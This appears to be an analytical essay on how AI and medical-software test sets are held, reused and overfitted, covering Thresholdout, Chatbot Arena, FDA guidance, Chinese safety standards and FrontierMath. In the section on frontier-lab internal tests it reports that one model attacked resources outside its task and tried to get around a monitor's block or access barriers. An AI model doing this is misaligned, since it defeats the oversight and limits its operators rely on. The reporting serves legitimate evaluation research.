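1. The developer submits a system, and the holder computes its score on the training data, which the developer can see.
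2. The holder also computes its score on the held-out set and compares the two.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the holder returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree. A little random noise in the threshold hides exactly where the line falls.
4. If they differ by more, the system has probably overfitted its training data. The holder returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
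5. When the budget reaches zero, the holder stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out item can affect an answer, so the developer can't fit its system to particular items. This idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Until the budget runs out, every answer is close to the true rate with high probability. The number of questions a developer can ask may grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

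Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. When the analyst checked the held-out data through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. In another run, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

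The proven guarantee needs far more data than this. For 27 questions, an error of 0.02 and a 0.05 chance of failure, the theorem requires nearly 30 million held-out items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

The basic form of Thresholdout also works poorly for modern models. A model that has memorised much of its training data scores near 100% on it, so almost every comparison with the held-out score would use up some of the budget. But the proof works with any estimate in place of the training score, so a developer could submit its own prediction of the held-out score, which the holder would confirm or correct.

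### Retakes

A developer can also pass by luck if it makes enough attempts, even if it learns nothing from them. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a pass mark of 82%, and a system's true success rate is 80%. Its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so it passes about 6% of the time. In 27 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.94^27, or about 80%.

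The holder would have to raise the pass mark to roughly 83.6% to bring the chance of a lucky pass in 27 independent attempts back to about 6%. A good system with a true rate of 84% would then fail its first attempt about 35% of the time, compared with about 4% at the old mark. It is fairer to limit the number of attempts or pool the results of all of them.

Attempts on the same items are not independent, because a set that happens to be easy for one version of a system is usually easy for the next. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

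Similar systems share much of their luck, so additional attempts add less. If the 27 systems in the example agree with each other on 85% of items, the chance that at least one passes falls from 80% to about 40%. At 95% agreement, which is plausible for small variations on one model, it is about 20%. (Both figures use a normal approximation and assume that every pair of systems is equally similar.)

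Using a new set for every retake prevents a developer from fitting its system to old items, but it also gives the system another opportunity to pass by luck, which brings the chance of a pass back towards 80%. A holder that replaces items therefore still needs to count attempts.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested that many private variants before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found these variants by collecting votes from the site between January and March 2025. They found another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. In the same period, Google had 10 private models on the main leaderboard and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had submitted its own models to the site.

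Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests many variants with an average rating of 1200 and keeps the best. They report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

In a live experiment, they also submitted the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so the 17-point gap between the identical models is ordinary noise. This supports the argument, because a provider that can hide its lower score can keep one that is higher by chance.

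In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's operators estimate that the effect is a tenth of the claimed size or less. They object that the simulation draws ratings from a bell curve instead of calculating them from votes, so its result depends entirely on how wide the researchers made the curve. The operators' own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences.

The gain in the operators' simulation could come only from luck, because the submissions were identical. Singh and colleagues' variants differed, so part of their gain came from finding a version that voters preferred. The live experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect of luck. If its margins are the usual 95% ones, luck typically moves a rating by about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would be rated a little over 20 points too high. That error is smaller than Singh and colleagues' simulation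 suggests but not negligible, and it would shrink as more votes came in.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias from testing several variants "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote on the released model. LMArena promised to state openly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider tests more than 10 at once, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. New votes correct a lucky score, but a lucky pass on a fixed test set stands unless someone tests the system again on new items.

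The operators also stressed that they publish only the released model's score. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this doesn't address the problem, because providers can still choose which model to release after seeing the private scores, and the public never sees the other scores. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each provider to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three. For an acceptance test, publishing every score seems more important than limiting variants, because a buyer who knows that a model passed on its provider's 27th attempt can give the result less weight.

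Private testing also benefits providers because each variant collects questions from real users. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, and it had a win rate of 49.9% on a related test, compared with 23.5% without Arena data. This gain comes from learning the kind of question the site's users ask, so new votes from the same users would not remove it.

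### Reused test sets for medical devices

Medical device makers have a strong reason to reuse test sets, because expert-labelled scans and patient records are expensive to collect. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that testing a series of updates on one set can produce misleadingly good results. This problem has grown since the FDA began to let companies plan future updates to an AI device when they first apply.

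In *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (2021), Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues repeatedly modified and retrained five kinds of machine-learning model, testing them each time on the same small test set. The measured AUC rose well above the true AUC. Thresholdout, a method that adds noise to test results, reduced this bias but made each measurement less certain. This uncertainty matters most when the test set is small, which is also when reuse does the most harm.

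Feng and colleagues looked for a method that works with small test sets. The holder tells the developer only whether it has approved each update, but that restriction alone does not keep worse models from being approved. In one simulation, the test set had 100 cases and the original model was already the best possible, so none of the 50 proposed updates could improve it. The simulated developer kept changing the model in whichever direction had won approval. When the holder applied the usual statistical test to every update, with a 10% chance of error each time, it approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the holder believed that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

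A standard correction divides the 10% allowance equally among all the systems the developer might submit. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible systems, so each gets about 0.0003%, and many good updates fail. Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost allowance in three ways. When an update passes, its share goes to later updates. The holder also accounts for how similar the updates are. In one version, the developer files a detailed update plan in advance, and the holder can be less strict with updates that stay close to it.

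All the corrected methods kept the chance of approving a worse model to 10%. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the standard correction approved an average of 2 of the 15 updates and the best new method approved 5.5. The final approved model had an AUC of 0.75 with the standard correction and 0.80 with the new method. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on records from 500 intensive-care admissions, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead. These results are good evidence for using pass-or-fail reports when a regulator has to reuse a small test set.

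### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Heavily reused public tests have held up better than the theory might suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, after researchers had used the originals for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

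These drops probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because of adaptive overfitting. Researchers had more opportunity to fit newer models to the old test, so overfitting should have made those models drop the most. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. When Recht and colleagues built a version from only the easiest of their new images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

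Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it randomly splits each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no adaptive overfitting in most of them. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy.

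Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or non-random splits. The public part of one test set had only 90 items. Another test set had about 4,000 items, but they came from brain recordings of just seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle limits how often competitors may submit, and competitors know that the hidden part of the test set decides the prize, so they gain nothing by overfitting the public part. A developer whose licence depends on its score on the reused set has a stronger reason to overfit it.

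These findings are reassuring for a test with thousands of randomly drawn items, used by developers who are mostly trying to build better systems. They are much less reassuring for a test like Aidoc's, which has 280 scans per condition and a fixed pass mark. A score inflated by 1 point hardly affects a leaderboard, but it can turn a fail into a pass for a system just below the mark.

A holder can split the test set as Kaggle does, reporting scores on one part while the developer is still working and basing the acceptance decision on a single run on the other, hidden part. If the system fails that run and the developer wants another attempt, the hidden part has also started to become less reliable as a test.

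## Test sets held by the developer

A developer that holds its own test set can run the test as often as it likes, and outsiders learn about failed attempts only if the developer tells them. Aidoc's test worked this way, and so do most of the tests that leading AI companies run before a release. The arrangement has some advantages that an outside holder would struggle to match.

### The case for letting developers test themselves

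A developer sees where its system fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes tests made from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Outside testers would have to guess at many of these faults, and privacy makes it hard to share users' conversations with them.

OpenAI ran one of its tests after an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face and centred on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second copy of the prize in the testing system, where a model could reach it only by attacking something outside its task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on this second copy in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An outsider might not have thought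 to test for this behaviour.

Developers can also test a system long before it is finished. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses can seem to know less about them than it does. A validator could do the same only with continuous access to unreleased models. The developer also pays for this testing. For one biology test, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had collected results from 57 human specialists for comparison.

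These are strong reasons for a developer to have a large private test set and use it every day, but weaker reasons for a buyer or regulator to accept the resulting score, because the developer benefits if its system passes.

### How a conflict of interest works without fraud

The developer's interests can affect a test result even if nobody falsifies it. Making a test takes dozens of judgement calls, and people who want their product to succeed can make each one in good faith and still favour the product.

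A developer's choice of test items can bias the results. The FDA advises makers of radiology software not to add cases to a test set because of how the software performed on them. Choosing items this way can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules) with a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose an older and a newer model each mishandle 10% of prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that the older model mishandled, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%. Similar models share many failures, so the real distortion is smaller. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' low scores are to be expected, but the choice of prompts probably also exaggerates the new model's lead.

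The developer can also influence the result by choosing the scoring rule. Suppose a lesion fills a 10-millimetre square on a scan, and the software marks a square of the same size 4 millimetres to the right. One common rule counts this as a hit because the centre of the mark lies inside the lesion. Another divides the area where the squares overlap by the total area they cover, which gives 60/140, or 43%, so the mark is a miss if the threshold is 50%.

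A change in the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts its scores for length. This is sensible, since padding an answer shouldn't raise its score. Before the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 and the older GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7. After the adjustment, Astra scored 58.3 and Terra scored 57.0. OpenAI published both sets of figures, but a developer that published only one could choose which model ranked higher.

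Reruns introduce bias when a team looks for mistakes only after a disappointing score, because it will fix the errors that lowered its scores and keep the errors that raised them. This happens even if every correction is justified. Test mistakes do occur. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after release because it had configured the test wrongly.

The developer also decides how to report an awkward result. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns, and the helpful-only version scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to be informative and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the result. But the objection to simulated people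 would have applied equally to a reassuring score, and a developer has less reason to raise it in that case.

### China's question banks

China has written developer-held tests into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and it supports the registration of those services with the authorities, who also run their own tests. Companies that have to meet the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

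The standard lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination, breaches of privacy and seriously inaccurate medical information. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all of them. Appendix B, which is "for reference", describes how to check this with question banks that the provider builds itself:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
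|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% of outputs free of risks on each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last bank is a good safeguard. A model that refused everything would pass the other two tests, but it would fail this one.

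The provider has much more freedom in the main bank. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks, but only 20 for each of the other 14. A model could fail all 180 questions on nine of those 14 risks and still give acceptable answers to 91% of a 2,000-question bank. The sampling method also sets no limit on repeat draws. If a model always gives the same answers and answers 89% of the bank acceptably, it has about a 9% chance of reaching the pass mark on a random sample of 1,000 questions. With five independent draws, its chance of passing at least once is about 37%.

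TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. The predecessor sets the same bank sizes and pass marks. It lets a provider assess itself or hire an outside firm. The provider's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign a self-assessment, but nobody from outside the company has to.

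Both documents give a monthly interval for updating the risk questions and the questions a model should refuse, but neither makes it compulsory. The main text of the 2024 document says the update "should" be monthly, which is a recommendation and can't affect the overall verdict. Only updating "in a timely manner" is compulsory. The 2025 standard moves the monthly update to the reference appendix. Neither document specifies how many questions an update must replace, so a provider could meet the monthly interval by changing one question each time.

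### Tuning and testing on the same bank

GB/T 45654-2025 suggests measures for making a model safer, including a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". The provider uses this bank to optimise the model, then tests it again. The standard gives the bank for the 90% test a different name, but does not require the two banks to contain different questions.

Suppose a model responds safely to 80% of new questions and fails 400 of the 2,000 in the provider's test bank. The provider trains it on those 400 until it handles all of them, so it now scores 100% on the bank. If the model has learned only how to respond to those particular questions, it will still score 80% on new ones. If it has learned to recognise the underlying risks, it might score 95% on new ones. Both outcomes are plausible, since Spiesberger's model improved on unseen items while Schaeffer's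 models did not.

If a model passes a test set held by its developer, that is good evidence that the developer has fixed the failures it knew about. This evidence is useful, particularly when the set consists of questions the model once got wrong, but it is not an estimate of how the model will respond to questions nobody has tried yet.

A provider could get that estimate with little extra work by testing the model on each month's new questions before using them for tuning. At a score near 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 200 new questions and 1 point with 900. The estimate would still depend on how hard the provider made the new questions.

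### The FDA's conditions for reusing test data

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) also leaves the test data with the maker but discourages reusing the same cases. Its nonbinding recommendations cover software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, such as lung nodules on an X-ray, but not triage programs like Aidoc's.

If a maker has retrained its algorithm since the last test, or the algorithm is new, the FDA encourages testing on newly acquired, independent cases. If the maker has changed only something like the style of the on-screen marks, it may be enough to show the old cases to doctors who do not know the earlier results. A maker that wants to reuse cases in other circumstances should demonstrate that this does not introduce "unreasonable bias" and that the integrity of the data is intact. The FDA recommends an audit trail and six controls:

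- The maker selects the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It retires data from outdated equipment or imaging protocols that no longer represent current practice.
- It places "a small fixed limit" on the number of times it can use a case for assessment.
- It maintains a firewall so that nobody outside the regulatory assessment team, especially anyone who works on the algorithm, has access to the data. Others receive only summary results.
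- It logs every access to the data, including who accessed it, the test conditions and the summary results.
- It uses new readers, the doctors who interpret the images, in each new clinical study.

The audit trail should show that no cases leaked between the training and test sets and that the maker finalized the algorithm before testing it. It should also show how much the maker used the same cases to test other algorithms or designs, including tests whose results it never reported to the FDA. This testing history matters most because it shows whether the submitted result is the best of many.

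The maker should also report performance separately on reused and new cases, so that the FDA can look for signs of tuning. This check is weak when the overlap is small. If a maker draws 300 cases at random from a database of 2,000 for each of two tests, about 45 cases will appear in both. With a true success rate near 80%, the difference in measured success rate between the 45 reused cases and the 255 new ones has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so only severe tuning would be detectable.

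Companion guidance from the FDA recommends that makers keep test data "independent and sequestered" from development data. It also recommends that they set the scoring process and the main performance measures before collecting the test results, and provide a history of how they built and used the test and development databases.

A pass under these conditions is much stronger evidence than a pass on a Chinese provider's tuning bank, because the people improving the algorithm have not seen the cases. But the maker still decides which hospitals supply the images, and the FDA does not give a number for the "small" limit.

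### Internal tests at frontier laboratories

At the leading AI laboratories, the company that holds the test set usually also decides whether to accept the system. OpenAI requires models like GPT-6 Astra to undergo alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before its staff can use the models widely as coding agents. These tests can block internal use, but OpenAI's description of them doesn't include the score needed to pass.

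OpenAI wrote several of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra cannot have trained on them. One test begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In another, the model runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence than a score on a tuning bank, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI about when it wrote the tests.

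Anthropic gives clearer thresholds for some of its tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score is worrying. It considers a score notable if it exceeds 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks, or reaches the expert average of 0.221 on a set of virology questions with images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks and 0.58 on the questions. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for 1 of 10 viruses, and would have had to do so for all 10 to raise even "low concern".

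Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic training produce known biological or chemical weapons, and it applied safeguards on that assumption. It also decided, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. That decision relied heavily on specialists' accounts of the model's weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas. Expert judgement is reasonable here, because a single score would be a crude measure of this ability, but it gives the developer discretion in a decision that affects its sales.

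Laboratories sometimes act against their short-term commercial interests. Anthropic decided not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. These decisions are evidence against the view that internal testing is only for show, although outsiders cannot know how often similar evidence led to no action.

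Outsiders can put their own questions to a released model, rerun public benchmarks and compare a company's documents with each other, but they can't see private test items, discarded runs or unreported results. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic corrected two errors in its report on Claude Mythos 5. The summary had rated alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section rated it "very low", which any careful reader could have noticed. The report had also described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet applied to the published scores, which an outsider would have struggled to discover without the grading records.

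### Safeguards that an auditor can check

A developer can keep its test set and still make its results more credible by letting an outside auditor inspect its internal controls. The auditor can interview staff and check who has permission to open the test files, to verify that the test team is separate from the team building the system. But both teams still work for the same company, and the same executives may decide their pay. The team building the system also still receives summary scores, which are enough to cause adaptive overfitting.

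Access logs let the auditor count attempts, including any that the company left out of its report. But the log records only access through the official system, so it misses any use of a copied file. The company could also edit its own log without being detected, unless it sends a digital fingerprint of each entry to an outsider when the entry is made.

A company can also seal a test set by publishing its fingerprint, as Cruz and Aji propose, but the fingerprint doesn't show who had already read the questions or prove that the test is new. OpenAI would need to show that the tests it wrote after training were new. A company could do this by publishing a fingerprint of the finished model and then writing questions about material that appeared later. A company could also seal ten test sets and open only the one with the best result, so it should have to list every sealed set in a public register.

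Pass marks are easy to verify if the company files them with an outsider before the test, along with the scoring rules and the number of runs it will allow itself. The FDA already does something similar when makers ask it to review their test protocols before a study begins. But the company also chooses the questions, which determine whether a 90% pass mark is demanding or trivial. Someone outside the company has to read at least a random sample of the questions to judge how hard they are.

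## Test sets held by independent validators and buyers

An outsider who can judge a company's test questions could also write and keep them. Such a validator gains less than the developer does when a system passes, but its independence depends a good deal on who pays for the testing.

| Validator | Who pays | Example | What a harsh result could cost the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Donors and grants, sometimes developers | Epoch AI | Commissions and early access to models |
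| Commercial evaluation company | Customers, who often include developers | Scale AI | Other business with the same developer |
| Audit firm | The developer under audit | Accenture, working for Anthropic | The next contract |
| Buyer | The buyer | A hospital trying a program on its own scans | A product its staff may already want |

Accenture, a consultancy, is new to this work. Anthropic set up an evaluation practice with it in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The four groups also overlap. For example, Epoch AI is a research institute, but a developer commissioned its best-known test.

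### Who controls FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve, and sometimes days. Epoch announced it in November 2024. A month later OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3, and only then did the public learn that OpenAI had paid for the test. The terms appear in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

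- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It has the questions and solutions for all but 50. For those 50, which Epoch was still finalising, it would receive only the questions.
- Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement.

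Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch concedes that it should have done so systematically. Even when it announced the partnership, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Epoch held the test set but did not control it. OpenAI owned the problems, had its own copy, knew most of the answers and had a veto over when the arrangement was made public. Epoch's one strong right was to publish its own results.

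That right did not help with the o3 score, because OpenAI had run the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems. Epoch's later results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems (180 from an early version, while Epoch used 290).

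Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke this promise. But a developer can keep such a promise and still run every new version of a model on the problems to see which changes help, and no other developer could do that with FrontierMath.

The 50 held-out problems offer limited protection. If a model's true success rate were 40% on both groups, the gap between its scores on the 250 exposed problems and the 50 held-out ones would have a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points. An inflated score would therefore have to be about 15 points too high to stand out. OpenAI also sees the questions, and specialists spending two days on each could solve all 50 in 100 working days, a small effort for a company of its size.

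OpenAI still has privileged access. It commissioned another batch of harder problems, presumably those that Epoch calls Tier 4. After finding errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026. This version has 295 problems in the main set and 43 in Tier 4, and 12 of the 338 are public. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the test and has "exclusive access to a subset", and refers readers to a separate conflict-of-interest statement. The main improvement is that anyone who looks up a score now sees this notice beside it.

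Epoch negotiated better terms with another developer. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test the model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept full editorial control and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem out of 48. Connection errors affected eight of the problems, which Epoch generally counted as wrong under its rules. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer's money is less of a threat when the validator decides what to publish.

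Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also describes a set of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can check any solution. No answer key exists, so a sponsor cannot see it and nobody can leak it. This works only where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and a score of zero would mean little because no human expert has solved the problems either.

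### Validators that sell training data

Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also sells training data to AI developers. Bansal and Maini named OpenAI and Cohere as customers. A company in this position could choose test questions that suit a client, or its staff could unintentionally favour a client by writing similar tasks for the training data and the test.

Bansal and Maini also simulated the bias they expect from annotators who judge models trained on their own answers. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert annotators at two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the new models' responses to 805 other questions. Claude chose the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 49% of the time. Switching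 judges moved each new model's rating by 44 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale.

A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but the experiment cannot show which judge was more biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o and suggest that the two may evaluate differently. But both percentages come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals.

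The effect at a real company is probably smaller. A single AI model has uniform tastes, while a data company employs many people who disagree with each other. Taste also matters little when answers are simply right or wrong, as in the mathematics test on SEAL. (Maini had an interest of his own, as he also worked for DatologyAI, which prepares training data.)

The main safeguards described in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (Scale AI, 2024) are unpublished questions and a limit on entry. A developer's model can normally enter a leaderboard only the first time that developer encounters the questions. This is stricter than anything Chatbot Arena does, because each developer gets one attempt per question set and so has no chance to overfit adaptively. However, Scale makes exceptions for the models readers most want to compare, admitting "major launches"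 where it judges the risk to be low and showing them greyed out with a warning.

These rules protect the test from developers but don't address Scale's own interests. To address those, Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work. In 2025 it introduced a leaderboard based on its contributors' votes and added another safeguard, a promise in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) never to sell or share the kind of data the leaderboard uses until the data is at least 60 days old. Scale seems free to sell it after that. Older data could still help a developer prepare a model for the leaderboard, because people probably ask much the same kinds of question two months later, and the model that Singh and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena data improved by learning what kind of question to expect.

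By then Scale had a more serious conflict of interest, because Meta, whose models compete on such leaderboards, had invested $14.3 billion in the company. Limiting data sales cannot resolve doubts about that investment. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* reports that Scale lost notable customers in the following months, though they may have had several reasons to leave.

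Sometimes the validator competes with the companies it ranks. Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and its staff ranked eleven outside systems using a private test built for the company's own release decisions. *IBIB* (2026), which reports the results, discloses that competitors sell several of these systems and admits that readers cannot check a private test. Iterate.ai uses a digital fingerprint to detect changes to its test files, but a fixed set of questions can still favour the company that wrote it.

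### Tests held by the buyer

A buyer usually wants an accurate answer, and it can test a system on the work it needs done. An outside test may measure something else, even if it is secret and honest. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Replacing public tests with private ones made scores match customer satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few, depending on which skills the private tests rewarded. The simulation relies on many assumptions, and the researchers offer the result as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because hiding the questions does not make them relevant to a particular buyer.

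The main weakness of a buyer's test is its small size. Suppose a hospital tries a program on 400 of its own scans, 20 of which show an obstructed bowel. If the program catches 17 of the 20, its sensitivity is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so the hospital cannot tell a poor program from an excellent one. If the true sensitivity is about 90%, the hospital needs 100 obstructions to reduce the standard error to 3 percentage points, which means about 2,000 scans at the same rate.

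The hospital could search its archive for more cases of obstruction, as long as its staff remember that the enriched set no longer reflects how often obstructions occur. Several hospitals could also pool their scans, but they would need to agree on an answer key and on who would hold the pooled set.

Some buyers sign away the right to test at all. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered an unnamed, prominent law school a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of the system. The school had its own AI committee and experts in AI governance but still nearly accepted the terms. Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. Ho and colleagues suspect that the clause may have been standard text, in which case other buyers who notice it could probably get it removed too.

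American federal agencies are in a stronger position because procurement rules already let them inspect and test what they buy, and require a trial of a new product before a full purchase. Guidance from April 2025 also requires AI contracts to support regular monitoring and independent evaluation. It forbids terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" a vendor's test methods or results, though it is unclear whether an outside evaluator working for the agency counts as internal. A later administration could withdraw this guidance, so Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress make contractual bans on testing unenforceable for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

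Buyers who are free to test a system may still test it badly, especially after they have bought it. The US Department of Homeland Security reported that a program for spotting suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten its target on every measure. The measures included the program's uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not its accuracy or how often it flagged innocent people. An official who championed a purchase has some of the same reasons as a developer to prefer an easy test.

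### Bank models and credit ratings

Finance has tried both internal and paid outside checks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. It advised that the people who validate a model should generally not develop or use it, or have a stake in whether it passes. They could still work for the same bank. Developers could do some of the checking if an independent party reviewed that work critically.

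This separation suits banks because a bank that approves a bad model may lose its own money, and government examiners can inspect its work. When a company sells a bad AI system, its customers bear much of the loss. The same separation is useful inside an AI company, but its executives have less reason to welcome bad news.

A validator that a developer selects and pays faces the same pressure to please its client as the rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were outside firms, but banks paid them to rate securities backed by mortgages. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many of the ratings were far too generous, and investors who relied on them lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

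### Fees, repeat business and access

There are few leading AI developers, so an evaluator can easily come to depend on one of them. A validator paid only by four developers gets a quarter of its income from each on average, and might have to dismiss staff if it lost one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats revenue from a client as "material" when it could reasonably seem to threaten an auditor's independence. It notes that auditors who also work for other kinds of company could avoid this more easily.

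Even if every validator is honest, a developer can gain by hiring several and publishing only a passing result. Suppose a system is slightly below the required standard and has a 30% chance of passing any one validator's secret test by luck. A developer that hires three validators with separate test sets has a 66% chance of at least one pass, if the results are independent. A buyer who sees the certificate therefore needs to know how many other validators tested the system. A public register would show this if every engagement were recorded before testing started.

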